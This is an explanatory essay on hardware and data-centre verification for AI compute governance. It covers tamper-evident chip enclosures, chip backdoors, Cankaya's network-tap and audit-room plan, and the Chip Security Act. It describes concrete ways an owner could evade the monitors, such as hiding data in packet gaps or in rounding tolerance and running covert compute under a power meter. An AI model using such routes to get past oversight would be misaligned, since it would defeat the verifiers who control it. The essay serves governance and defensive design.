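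Besides the outside test of the tamper-evident enclosure, Petrie and Aarne proposed red-teaming the guarantee processor and the software that judges workloads. Once engineers had combined the components, red teams would attack the whole system. The development effort would cost $10 million to $100 million, much of which would have to be spent on people. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which proposes a simpler device for monitoring data centres, predicts that the parts for a small demonstration will cost very little compared with the engineers and red-teamers.

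Nobody seems to have published a red-team test of a flexHEG enclosure since Ansari noted the gap in April 2026.

Chipmakers pay for some testing. As of late November 2026, NVIDIA had a public bounty for two software toolkits, with rewards of up to $15,000. A separate programme covers all NVIDIA products but offers no reward. Both exclude attacks that need physical access to a victim's device. That exclusion makes sense when the owner is the victim, but with a governance feature the owner is the likely attacker. Neither programme would reward someone who worked out how to extract an H100's identity key in a laboratory, although this is exactly the kind of flaw that matters for governance. Intigriti, which hosts both programmes, has also announced private bounties with NVIDIA, which may be broader.

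In December 2021, Intel raised its top bug bounty reward for certain hardware and firmware from $100,000 to $150,000 for a year, according to PortSwigger's *Intel adds payout bonuses as it migrates bug bounty program to Intigriti*. By September 2026, the program appeared to be suspended. *Intel suspends bug bounty program that paid up to $100,000 per flaw* (Downing, 2026) reports that Intel gave no reason and that the replacement pays nothing.

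AI may be making bug bounties harder to run, because it can generate an invalid report in seconds that takes much longer to check. Google froze part of its open-source bounty until 2027 after receiving a large number of invalid AI-generated reports, according to *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program amid flood of invalid AI slop* (Uko, 2026).

A prize for a physical attack could avoid this problem by requiring a result that is easy to verify. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* describes a one-month, $10,000 prize for the first person to read a secret value out of one of the company's chips. The organiser knows the value and can check each entry against it. The same method would work for an AI accelerator's identity key, using a test chip with a key that no verifier accepts.

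The reward would have to be much larger, though. In the earlier cost example, an owner of 100,000 chips stood to gain almost $2 billion from a flaw in the licence check. No bounty could match that, but a $15,000 reward gives a skilled attacker little reason to choose the AI chip over other work, or to report a flaw rather than sell it privately.

Official interest in better testing may be growing. NIST held a workshop on hardware security standards in January 2026, and its *Workshop Report on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards* describes a growing consensus in favour of a coordinated, evidence-based approach, though this is still far from test results for a particular chip.

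### When nobody has reported a break

The lack of publicly known breaks of the best enclosures is only weak evidence that they would stop a state attacker. The less likely the public would be to hear of a break, the weaker this evidence is.

Consider someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that a state can open a certain enclosure. If it can, there might be a 20% chance that the fact would have become public by now. After hearing nothing, this person should lower their estimate only to

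(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) = 44%.

If many independent teams had attacked the enclosure and promised to publish their results, the chance of hearing about a break might be 90%. Hearing of none would then lower the estimate to about 9%.

Keeping a design secret makes it less likely that skilled outsiders will test it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) relates an anecdote about a laboratory that does "90%" of its red-teaming on open-source hardware. Open designs are much easier to study, and their makers tend to be more willing to fix the flaws that testers find. This is only one laboratory, but others probably have the same incentive. If so, a closed product may have a clean record partly because skilled testers have spent their time on other hardware.

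Petrie and Aarne write that attackers have a greater advantage in hardware security than in cryptography, which is why vendors rely on secrecy. A vendor could have its design properly tested without publishing it by giving it to a red team under a confidentiality agreement. Outsiders would then have to trust the red team, so it would help if they had a say in choosing it.

### Publishing a flaw

A researcher who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually tells the maker, waits for a fix and then publishes. Publication gives customers a reason to install the fix, but it also shows a customer who wants to defeat a chip's governance features how to do so. If the flaw is in the silicon, a chip sold just before publication could be exposed for its whole working life.

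Keeping a flaw secret can also do harm, because regulators and treaty partners would keep trusting reports that a chip's owner had learned to forge. Both of NVIDIA's programmes forbid researchers from disclosing their findings without the company's consent. This protects customers while engineers work on a fix, but it leaves a foreign government dependent on the company's assurance that the chips are secure.

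A reasonable compromise for domestic regulation is for the testers to tell the regulator everything immediately but publish only the number of attempts, the number of successes and the cost. They could release the method once the affected chips were obsolete. Until then, the regulator could inspect those chips more often or stop relying on the broken feature.

This works much less well for a treaty, where each government is both a verifier and a possible attacker. Telling all the parties about a flaw shows the states that the hardware is supposed to restrain how to defeat it. A government's testers might also report minor flaws and keep the most useful one secret for later use. Mixed teams from rival countries would make withholding a flaw riskier, since neither side could be sure the other had missed it.

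Testing before deployment avoids much of the dilemma. Raspberry Pi assumed its chip had weaknesses and wanted to find them before customers used it widely in secure products. For AI chips, the time to offer a large prize is when engineers have working samples and can still change the design. The drawback is a delay of several months, which a chipmaker racing to release its next product will not welcome.

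### Looking for backdoors

Red teams mostly look for mistakes, but a backdoor is a weakness that somebody added on purpose and tried to hide. If it responds only to a secret signal, testers could send the chip millions of commands without triggering it.

Petrie and Aarne give the example of a state that helps to develop a flexHEG and steers the enclosure towards a design that a particular laser attack can defeat. They think such weaknesses may be very difficult to rule out. For the guarantee processor, they mainly suggest an open design that is checked against physical scans of randomly chosen chips, which is similar to Bellemare's suggestion.

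Design review and chip scans are both necessary. Scans check whether chips match the published design, so they will miss a backdoor in the design itself, and reviewers have to find it. Changes made at the factory don't appear in the published design, so only a scan can reveal them.

The number of chips to scan depends on where the attacker made the change. A change to the masks, the master patterns for a chip's circuits, would appear in every chip made from them, so careful scans of a few might be enough. If the attacker altered only 1% of the chips, the inspectors would need to scan about 300, as in the earlier sampling example. Detailed scans can destroy the chip, and losing 300 accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $9 million. A guarantee processor is a much smaller and cheaper chip, which is one argument for keeping the security functions separate.

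The manufacturer's employees are another safeguard. An interviewee with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally know about a change to an existing chip's masks, because it requires several layers of approval and leaves a paper trail. An attacker would have to deceive or recruit them. This is less reassuring if the manufacturer's own government is behind the change.

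Designers can also make a backdoor harder to plant, for example by using a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user sets after manufacture. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* points out that an attacker at the factory cannot know in advance what those circuits will be. Petrie and Aarne add that an FPGA's regular structure might make it easier to scan. They also describe the option of buying guarantee processors from three manufacturers and following the majority, so that a backdoor in one would be outvoted. They caution, however, that adding processors may also give a saboteur more ways to disrupt the accelerator.

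*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the known countermeasures from design to production and concludes that none is sufficient alone. It recommends several layers of checks, with the most thorough reserved for the chips where an attack would do the most damage. Neutral organisations would carry out the checks, using methods that protect the manufacturers' trade secrets.

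Those organisations would need testing too. Regulators could use the same kind of blind trial as for seals, planting harmless changes in some sets of scans and leaving others alone. Editing the images would be far cheaper than manufacturing altered chips. The trial would test how well the auditors compare a scan with a design, but not whether their microscopes can see the smallest features of a real chip.

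## Verification that does not rely on the chip's own protection

Nobody can prove that a chip has no backdoor, and rival governments are unlikely to trust each other's assurances. Some researchers therefore want to verify AI work without relying on any chip that both sides must trust. They would guard the building that houses the chips, record the data going in and out, and later re-run a random sample of the work to check whether the owner had described it honestly.

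*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from MIRI, sets out a plan of this kind for a treaty between rival states. Many parts of the plan still need development. Cankaya wants a system that data centres can add to their existing hardware within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the hardware's cost and ideally less than 1%.

### Why guards come before seals

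Cankaya would use seals, PUFs and signing keys as extra layers of defence but never rely on them alone, mainly because a verifier cannot know everything a rival state can do. He thinks the problem of achieving full assurance against tampering by such an opponent is "unlikely to be solved in the near future (if ever)".

Signing keys also depend on the chipmaker, and a foreign government may doubt that the company could resist its home government. According to Cankaya, researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust for checking nuclear arms treaties, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

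In his plan, guards, cameras and sensors watch the site continuously. They track who enters and which devices each person touches, check the wiring of the monitoring equipment, and look for suspicious radio or sound signals. Inspectors examine random samples of the simpler components, along with any seals. The inspectors do not need to look inside the accelerators, because the plan treats the owner's accelerators as untrusted from the start.

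The owner could still tamper with the verifier's monitoring equipment, since it is inside the owner's building. Cankaya also concedes that a state could practise its attacks in secret on a replica. But there is much less hardware to protect. He suggests monitoring groups of a few hundred accelerators, so with one device for every 300, a cluster of 100,000 would need about 330 devices. These would probably also be easier to enclose than accelerators, because they should give off far less heat.

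### From a user's question to an audit

The plan depends on hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data. If the data changes by a single character, the code changes completely, and nobody can calculate the data from the code. An owner who hands over a hash can therefore keep the data secret, but can't swap the data later because the new data wouldn't match the hash.

Suppose someone sends a question to a chatbot:

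1. The question enters the cluster, and the answer leaves, over a fibre-optic link. A device called a network tap copies the traffic and calculates hashes of it, without working out which parts belong to which user.
2. The tap sends only the hashes to the verifier. The owner receives a copy of the same signal and can check that the tap isn't leaking secrets.
3. The owner keeps the original data, with a list of what each stretch of it contains.
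4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The owner must enter the matching data into a sealed audit room inside the data centre, together with the model and the settings needed to repeat the work.
5. The room contains at least three sets of computers. The owner trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each set checks the data against the hashes, re-runs the model and judges whether the work was allowed.
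6. If all the computers agree, the room releases a very short verdict, and both sides see exactly what leaves.

An owner who cannot produce the data, or whose data does not match the hash, fails the audit outright. If the re-run gives a different result, the owner may have lied or a machine may have malfunctioned. The two sides need an agreed procedure for finding out which, but Cankaya does not specify one. This gap is serious because an owner who can blame every mismatch on a fault has little reason to fear an audit.

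Both sides need to trust only simple parts that have no computing power. For example, the splitter that copies the signal can be two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can check under a microscope.

Re-running a large model takes powerful accelerators, which the verifier may not trust. Cankaya's solution is to give the accelerator the question but not the answer that the owner claims the model gave. A much simpler chip that the verifier trusts then compares the accelerator's answer with the claimed one. A rigged accelerator can't fake a match because it never receives the claimed answer.

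By the same arithmetic as in the blind trials of seals, 3,000 random checks without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the owner misreported no more than 0.1% of the work, whatever the size of the data centre. But Cankaya's example fleet of 200,000 GPUs handles about 17 billion requests a day, and 0.1% of that is 17 million. This might be acceptable for a rule against running an unapproved model at large scale, but not for a rule that a single answer could break, such as a ban on helping to design a biological weapon.

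Cankaya suggests zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative to the audit room. This cryptographic method lets the owner prove that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private data. At published speeds for a fairly small model, 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. Cankaya estimates that a model 100 times larger would need ten times as many GPUs for the same number of proofs.

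### The network tap

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya and four colleagues describe the tap and propose placing taps on every link between the data centre and the outside world.

The tap also has to stop the owner from hiding messages in the traffic. The owner could encode data in the gaps between packets, or in the arbitrary numbers that label each connection. The tap therefore releases packets on a fixed schedule and replaces those numbers with random ones. Whoever chose the random numbers could hide messages in them too, so each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the tap combines the two.

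The owner also needs protection, so each hash has to cover a long stretch of traffic. If it covered only a word or two, the verifier could hash every likely phrase and look for matches.

Storing a year of outgoing data from 100,000 GPUs would require about €22.5 million of hard drives under pessimistic assumptions, less than 1% of the data centre's cost. Cankaya and his colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. So far they have only simulated part of it in software, at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. Their estimate does not include installing the taps across a large fleet or guarding them for years.

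The largest leak they found was in the model's own answers. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. An auditor who re-runs a model therefore has to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest owner can use that tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits of data in each token (a word or part of a word). For 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens a second each, this comes to

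200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second,

enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

Exact re-execution would close this leak. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), Cankaya ran models repeatedly on rented NVIDIA GPUs and got identical results, down to the last bit, when he kept the type of GPU, the software and a few other settings the same. The exceptions were some models with compressed weights, whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order. Only one of these settings, the batch size (the number of requests the GPU processes together), changes while a model is in use, and the owner can record it as a single number each time.

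The auditor doesn't need the GPUs that ran the original calculations. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduced, bit for bit, a small language model's calculations on several types of NVIDIA GPU. The program is not yet fast, but an auditor only has to re-run a sample.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a similar system that could work without exact re-execution. It would measure how well a permitted computation predicts each token of the output. The better the prediction, the less hidden data the output could contain.

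Training is harder to audit than answering questions, which is a significant limitation because many proposed rules concern training. *If you can't trust then verify*, a LessWrong post that explains Cankaya's plan, points out that re-running part of a training run could occupy the whole data centre. Cankaya's paper notes that monitoring training requires either a boundary around the entire cluster or taps on its much faster internal links.

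### Hidden work that stays in the building

The taps make it hard to get the results of hidden work out of the building, but they do not directly prevent the work. MIRI's separate proposal for blocking radio and other leaks aims to limit secret transmissions to a few kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, sending out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. But the same channel could carry about 11 megabytes of text a day, well over a million words, so an owner who could not smuggle out a forbidden model could still use it in secret and read its answers.

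The verifier therefore also needs to know whether the chips did any undeclared work. A power meter outside the chips looks promising for this, because every operation uses energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work such a meter could miss.

An energy reading may not reveal hidden operations, because the energy used per operation depends on the data, the number format and the chip's voltage, all of which the owner controls. Suppose a declared operation uses between 0.8 and 1 unit of energy, and a hidden one uses 0.5. An owner who declares 100 operations can run them using only 80 units, but the verifier has to accept a reading of up to 100. The spare 20 units are enough for 40 hidden operations, if the chip has time to run them.

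Kimpson and his co-authors measured these ranges on NVIDIA A100 GPUs. In the worst case, the meter's readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the machine could do in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format. The 116% is an upper bound, but a cheating schedule that matched the expected energy use still hid at least 41%. When the verifier could re-run the declared work and impose the tightest restrictions, the bound fell to 5.9%.

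That is a large improvement, but 5.9% of a 100,000-GPU cluster is equivalent to 5,900 GPUs, nearly three times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. Power readings can support other evidence, but they cannot show that a large cluster did no forbidden training.

Cankaya also suggests checking the chips by filling their memory with random data and asking for pieces of it back. If the answers are correct and fast enough, the memory has no room left for anything else. Wiping a group of servers this way would take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for the drives. It could interrupt a hidden training run if the owner had nowhere else to save its progress. But Cankaya knows of no demonstration that the timing can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

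### A protected building in the SL5 standard

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* also puts a protected boundary around a room or building, but its purpose is to stop states from stealing a company's models. Its first draft, dated March 2026, adapts the rules that US intelligence agencies use for rooms containing secret material.

Any system with network access to a protected model must be inside a "Red Zone", whose walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier shielded against radio leaks. People enter through pairs of interlocking doors. At least two authorised people must be present at all times, and anyone without the highest clearance needs an escort. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how staff store the material.

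The systems that use the model directly are in an inner area, where hardware limits how fast data can leave. The draft does not give a figure for this limit. At one megabit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about three months to transfer out.

A building like this makes many physical attacks much harder. An intruder might defeat a typical seal in less than five minutes, but could hardly edit a chip's circuits in that time. Even so, the standard requires tamper protection on the accelerators too, because they have to decrypt the model to use it.

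The draft also lets the company's own security chief certify the site. This makes sense when the company wants to protect its models, but under a treaty the same company could be helping its government to cheat. The building could stay the same, but somebody else would have to be in charge of the guards, the alarms and the certification.

### What a guarded building can replace

| | Guarded building with taps | Hardened chip |
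|---|---|---|
| What needs protection | The site, its taps and an audit room | Every accelerator |
| Chips already in use | Covered, if the owner declares them | Mostly not covered without new hardware |
| Access to the site | Continuous | Occasional or none, depending on the design |
| If the chip moves elsewhere | Protection ends | Protection goes with the chip |
| If inspectors have to leave | Reports stop, but the chip keeps working | The chip can stop working |

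Security measures at the building could largely replace hardening on the chip for checking what a declared data centre does for its users, once engineers have built the taps and red teams have tested them. This would be easiest under domestic law. Harack and colleagues judge that serious effort could make verification of data centres possible within a few years, using narrow-purpose devices on site and a shared facility that both sides have checked.

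Treaties have given inspectors long-term access before. According to the LessWrong post, American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying any container large enough to hold a banned missile. Cankaya's plan would require more intrusive access, because the equipment and some of the guards would be inside the building, close to a country's most valuable models.

If a government leaves the treaty, the taps give other countries more time to respond. The verifier would notice the missing hashes almost immediately, whereas a broken seal might go unnoticed until the next inspection. If the government then began a 56-day training run, other countries would have nearly all 56 days to stop it. They would still need some other way to do so, because the taps cannot control the chips.

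Guarding a building doesn't help with chips the verifier doesn't know about. The network-tap paper places undeclared computing "fully outside" its scope. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify AI agreements treats tracking chips as a separate goal, to be met by in-person inspections or technical means. Once smuggled chips reach a secret data centre, only a feature that travels with them, such as a location check or an operating licence, can still have any effect. The same is true of declared chips once their owner has expelled the inspectors.

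## The argument for raising security in stages

Guards and network taps cannot follow a chip out of the building, so a regulator sometimes has to rely on protection in the chip itself, which is weak today. CNAS's answer was to start with weak protection and strengthen it in stages. The argument for this plan rests on five premises:

1. A weak early stage is useful in itself.
2. Regulators can match a chip's security to the place it is going.
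3. The stronger stages can arrive in time to matter.
4. Experience with one stage improves the next.
5. Somebody will pay.

The argument for raising security in stages assumes that the weak early stages do more good than harm. If they didn't, it would be better to wait for strong hardware. The argument also assumes that the strong stages arrive in time, because until they do, the governance features have only weak protection.

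### The value of a weak start

A firmware licence could run on existing chips within about a year, and most people who might want to evade it lack access to state laboratories. The licence would also require regulators to set up the ownership register and signing procedures that better-protected chips will need later.

Often, there is no existing protection for the first stage to replace. Ansari points out that rules in the EU, the UK and the United States have all relied on developers to report their own computing, with no independent technical check. Ansari would use the performance counters on today's GPUs for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate, and keep enclosed guarantee processors for harder settings. The counters would be the weakest option against a hostile owner.

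The danger is that officials trust the weak stage too much. Suppose a country imports 10,000 AI chips a year and smugglers divert 1,000 of them. A new firmware check stops 30% of the smuggling, which leaves 700. Reassured, officials allow exports to the country to rise to 15,000. If smugglers still try to divert a tenth of the chips, they now succeed with 1,050, more than before the check existed.

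In general, if a feature prevents a share *r* of diversion and exports grow by a fraction *g* because of it, diversion falls only when

(1 + *g*)(1 − *r*) < 1.

| Share of diversion the feature prevents | Growth in exports that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 900% |

CNAS avoided this problem in its first stage by proposing firmware licences only as an extra precaution for chips that companies would export anyway, which makes *g* zero. Politicians have been less careful, as in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a bill against chip smuggling that presented better detection as a way to give more countries "streamlined and larger shipments".

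Nobody has measured *r* for any feature on an AI chip, and it can drop suddenly. If someone publishes a way around the firmware, the feature may stop preventing anything, and the extra chips will already be abroad. A weak stage is therefore worth having for exports a government has already decided to allow, but it is a poor reason to allow new ones until independent testers have shown how hard the feature is to defeat.

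### Matching security to the destination

CNAS wanted the Department of Commerce to base export licences for different regions on the chip's security features. For example, a chip with only a firmware licence might go to a close ally, a tamper-evident chip might go to a country that admits inspectors, and a chip that disables itself when attacked might go to a country that doesn't admit them. Manufacturers could export some chips before the strongest protection was ready, and they would gain customers with each improvement.

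But chips can move between countries after they are sold. In March 2026, US prosecutors accused two Americans and a Chinese national of plotting to send 600 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $170 million, to China, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Pass the Chip Security Act*. Smugglers would buy wherever the rules required the least protection. Requiring excellent enclosures on chips sold to a risky country would achieve little if its buyers could get chips with a simple firmware check from a reseller in a neighboring country.

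One fix is to base the required protection on who the buyer is as well as where they are. A later version of the Chip Security Act, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would let the Secretary of Commerce vary the required protection by region and by party, taking into account the risk of diversion. An unknown reseller in a friendly country could then face stricter terms than an established cloud company in a less friendly one. But the amendment's requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States, so a smuggler could still try to buy unprotected chips there.

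Another fix is to put the same hardware in every chip and vary only the rules. CNAS notes that governments could mandate the features without using them immediately. To stop smuggling, though, the features need to be active from the start, because a smuggler can keep a chip offline, and a licence check that needs an activation message may then never turn on. Regulators could instead give a trusted buyer licences that last a year and a risky buyer licences that last a week. A chip stolen from the trusted buyer would still work for up to a year, but not indefinitely.

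Congress is meanwhile moving towards a simpler test for China, based on how powerful the chip is. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said the annual defence bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The older H200 can still be exported to China case by case (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Under such a ban, Blackwell chips could not be exported to China however well they were protected against tampering. Matching security to the destination would still make sense for the many countries that are neither close allies nor under a ban, which are also the ones smugglers are likely to use.

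### Can the stronger stages arrive in time?

In January 2024, CNAS estimated that adequate hardware security would take leading firms 18 months to four years. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne estimated that it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years for accelerators with built-in protection to displace older ones. These figures look far apart mainly because they count different things. CNAS's estimate ends when the engineers finish. Petrie and Aarne add two periods together:

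- one to four years for manufacturers to change all the leading designs
- 2.7 to 3.9 years after the launch for the previous generation to stop being useful in frontier AI development.

Replacing the first of these with CNAS's development time gives a total of 4.2 to 7.9 years, which is almost the same. Ansari adds four years of deployment to CNAS's figure, which gives 5.5 to 8 years.

| Estimate | What firms would have achieved | If they had started at publication | If they start in December 2026 |
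|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 18 months to 4 years | Finished developing the features | July 2025 to January 2028 | Mid-2028 to end of 2030 |
| Petrie and Aarne, 3.7 to 7.9 years | Displaced older chips in frontier AI | End of 2028 to early 2033 | August 2030 to late 2034 |
| Ansari, 5.5 to 8 years | Developed the features and deployed them widely | Late 2031 to April 2034 | Mid-2032 to end of 2034 |

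The last column is probably more realistic. CNAS's estimate assumed serious effort by leading firms, and its shortest deadline passed in July 2025. By late 2026, Nvidia had extended encryption across a whole rack. It had also announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that monitors chips across data centres and could indicate which country they are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). But customers choose whether to use the tool, and no AI accelerator on the market appears to come with a tamper-evident enclosure, a tamper response or a compulsory operating licence. Firms may have made more progress in private.

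Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. Companies were planning enormous data centres for 2025 to 2030, and AI development could continue on the same hardware well after that. By their figures, changing all the leading designs would take until between April 2026 and April 2029, so built-in protection could easily have missed the 2027 target. This is a large part of the case for adding enclosures and guarantee processors to existing accelerators. Add-ons could also reach countries that are not allowed to buy the newest chips, though an attacker could separate add-ons from the accelerator more easily than built-in protection.

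If work starts in December 2026, all but the fastest schedules run into the period, about 2032 to 2036, when Ansari expects today's governments to lose some of their control over advanced chipmaking. This comparison overstates the problem a little, because governments need that control most when they require manufacturers to change their designs. On Petrie and Aarne's figures, manufacturers would finish those changes between the end of 2027 and the end of 2030. Protected chips could continue to replace old ones after that, but buyers who dislike the protection could switch once a rival sells comparable chips without it. A further delay of two or three years would also use up most of the time between the design changes and the expected loss of control.

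Petrie and Aarne warn that old chips would take longer to displace if growth in the world's computing power slowed. If total computing power multiplies by *G* each year, every new chip has protection, and no old chips wear out, then the unprotected share of computing power after *t* years is 1/*G*<sup>*t*</sup>.

| Yearly growth in total computing power | Unprotected share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
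|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 40% | 16% | 3% |
| 2 times | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 1.5 times | 67% | 44% | 20% |

Even if old, less secure chips are a small share of the total, there may be enough of them to train large models. Based on the figures in Shavit's inspection study, about 3,800 H100s can perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 30 days. A company that kept 100,000 old H100s could complete about 26 such training runs a month, however many better-protected chips other people had bought. If regulators are concerned only with the most advanced AI, new hardware can take over quickly because old chips soon fall behind. But old chips can still reach a fixed limit on computation, so regulators enforcing one would need inspections or firmware to cover those chips until they wear out.

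### What one stage teaches the next

Much of what regulators learn from firmware licences would still be useful with better hardware. They would learn how many honest owners renew late, how often the signing service fails and which resellers lose track of their stock. They could also examine chips seized from smugglers. If the licence check on a seized chip still works, the smugglers probably had no way round it. If it doesn't, engineers can find out how the smugglers defeated it before building the next version.

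Manufacturers have fewer chances to learn from weaknesses in enclosures than from weaknesses in firmware. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that major changes to Nvidia's designs take about three years from design to rollout. If a weakness is found in 2027, an improved chip might therefore reach customers in 2030, and a fix for any weakness in that chip might follow in 2033. There may be time for only two or three such rounds before foreign competition weakens the position of today's chipmakers. In the same period, a manufacturer could release dozens of firmware versions.

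A flaw in an enclosure also remains until the enclosure is replaced. Suppose a maker has sold 200,000 enclosures at $1,500 each when researchers find a spot where a needle can get through without triggering the sensors. Replacing them all would cost $300 million, plus the work of opening every machine. Owners who wanted to exploit the flaw would have no reason to hand theirs in. The regulator might have to inspect these machines more often or stop trusting their reports.

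Making enclosures separately from the chip, at least at first, would let designers change them without waiting for the next accelerator. CNAS suggested that academic and commercial hardware-security laboratories could develop enclosures outside the chip companies, with NIST publishing standards and reference designs for the whole industry. The chip companies could build the best design into their chips once it had survived several rounds of attack.

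Attackers also learn from early stages. A firmware licence would give them years to study how the check works. If engineers reused the same code in a hardened security module, any flaw that attackers had found and kept secret would remain, and the expensive enclosure would not stop them from exploiting it. Petrie's plan to keep the same licence format is sensible because a format is easy to review, but reusing the code that reads the format is riskier.

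Defenders can learn only from attacks they hear about, so attackers could learn more than regulators from an early stage that lacks the red-teaming and bounties CNAS wanted alongside it. Almost none of that testing has happened in public, so there is still little public evidence that defenders will learn from early stages.

### Who would pay

CNAS's main proposal for funding was an "advance export market commitment". It adapted the idea from vaccines, where governments have guaranteed a market for a vaccine before anyone has developed it. The government would promise chip companies future access to foreign customers if they built a specified set of security features. For example, it could promise not to extend export controls to new countries, or to relax its presumption against licences for lower-risk customers in China. Chip companies had lost a lot of revenue to export restrictions, so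 CNAS expected the offer to appeal to them without costing public money.

A believable promise would probably be enough. Suppose development costs $100 million, the top of Petrie and Aarne's range for a flexHEG, and protection adds $1,500 to the cost of each chip, which would otherwise earn the company a profit of $15,000. Each additional sale then earns $13,500, so the company recovers its development costs after about 7,400 chips. These figures are illustrative, but a single large data centre can use more than ten times that many chips. A delayed launch would probably worry the company more than the development cost.

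Making the promise of access believable is much harder. A company that had started a four-year programme in January 2024 to win customers in China would finish in January 2028. By December 2026, Congress was close to banning sales of the best chips to China, however secure they were. An 18-month ban starting then would still be in force in January 2028, so the company would be unable to sell its best chips there even after building the features. The promise also gives companies no reason to protect chips that they can already sell freely.

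AI developers might pay for some of the same hardware to protect their models from theft. Opening one accelerator can be enough to steal a model, so developers should want an enclosure that is very hard to defeat even once, which is a stricter standard than most governance rules need. The draft SL5 standard already calls for tamper protection on accelerators. If leading developers adopted it, then even without an export policy, chipmakers would have a commercial reason to improve their enclosures.

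This demand is limited because a developer wants to keep other people out while controlling access itself. It will pay for sensors, encrypted links and protected memory, but it has no reason to pay for a check that stops it from training a forbidden model, or to let a regulator decide who may open the enclosure. Sales to security-conscious developers could therefore fund most of the hardware, but a government would still have to require the part that restrains the buyer. Adding that part would be far cheaper once the enclosure existed.

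### The Chip Security Act

The US came closest to putting a staged approach into law with the Chip Security Act. The bill appeared in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025).

Supporters then attached the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), came out on 8 December 2026. Shepardson and Freifeld report that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, lists the Chip Security Act as one of three export measures in the bill. The House Rules Committee was due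 to take up the bill on 9 December, with final votes in both chambers to follow (Techkoll, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*, 2026). As of that date the measure was not yet law.

The June 2026 amendment, which Representative Bill Huizenga offered for this defence bill, shows how the Act would work, though negotiators may have changed details since. It covers AI chips for data centres, and products containing them, when a company exports them or transfers them abroad. Within a year, each must have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted it to a country of concern. The techniques have to be feasible on the day the Act becomes law. The amendment lists several acceptable mechanisms:

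- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's approved site
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company that keeps secure control of them, or from another organisation the Secretary considers reliable
- location checks by signal delay, using secure software or firmware and a trusted server
- any other mechanism that the Secretary decides can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

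Only two of these, signal-delay checks and physical inspections, correspond to methods that met all of CSET's criteria. A company's own statement is reasonable evidence when the company is a large US cloud provider that runs the data centre and would lose a great deal by lying. A reseller's statement would be much weaker evidence, but the amendment's requirement of continuous control should exclude most resellers if Commerce applies it strictly.

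Earlier versions emphasized location more. An August 2025 text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) required the mechanism itself to permit location verification. The June version requires only evidence about diversion, so a chip could comply without any technical feature if auditors visited it.

The wording of the Chip Security Act also softened in 2026. In the March text, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), companies had to meet the one-year requirement to the maximum practicable extent, and the final rule had to require them to report failed checks and signs of tampering. In the June text, the requirement applied only as far as it matched the recommendations of a new Commerce study, and the rule "may include" a reporting duty. Without that duty, a company that found a broken seal or a spoofed signal might not have to tell anyone.

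### Is the requirement feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that Nvidia had privately said tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Foster, Nvidia's representatives put nothing in writing, but their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to *MIT Technology Review*'s request for confirmation.

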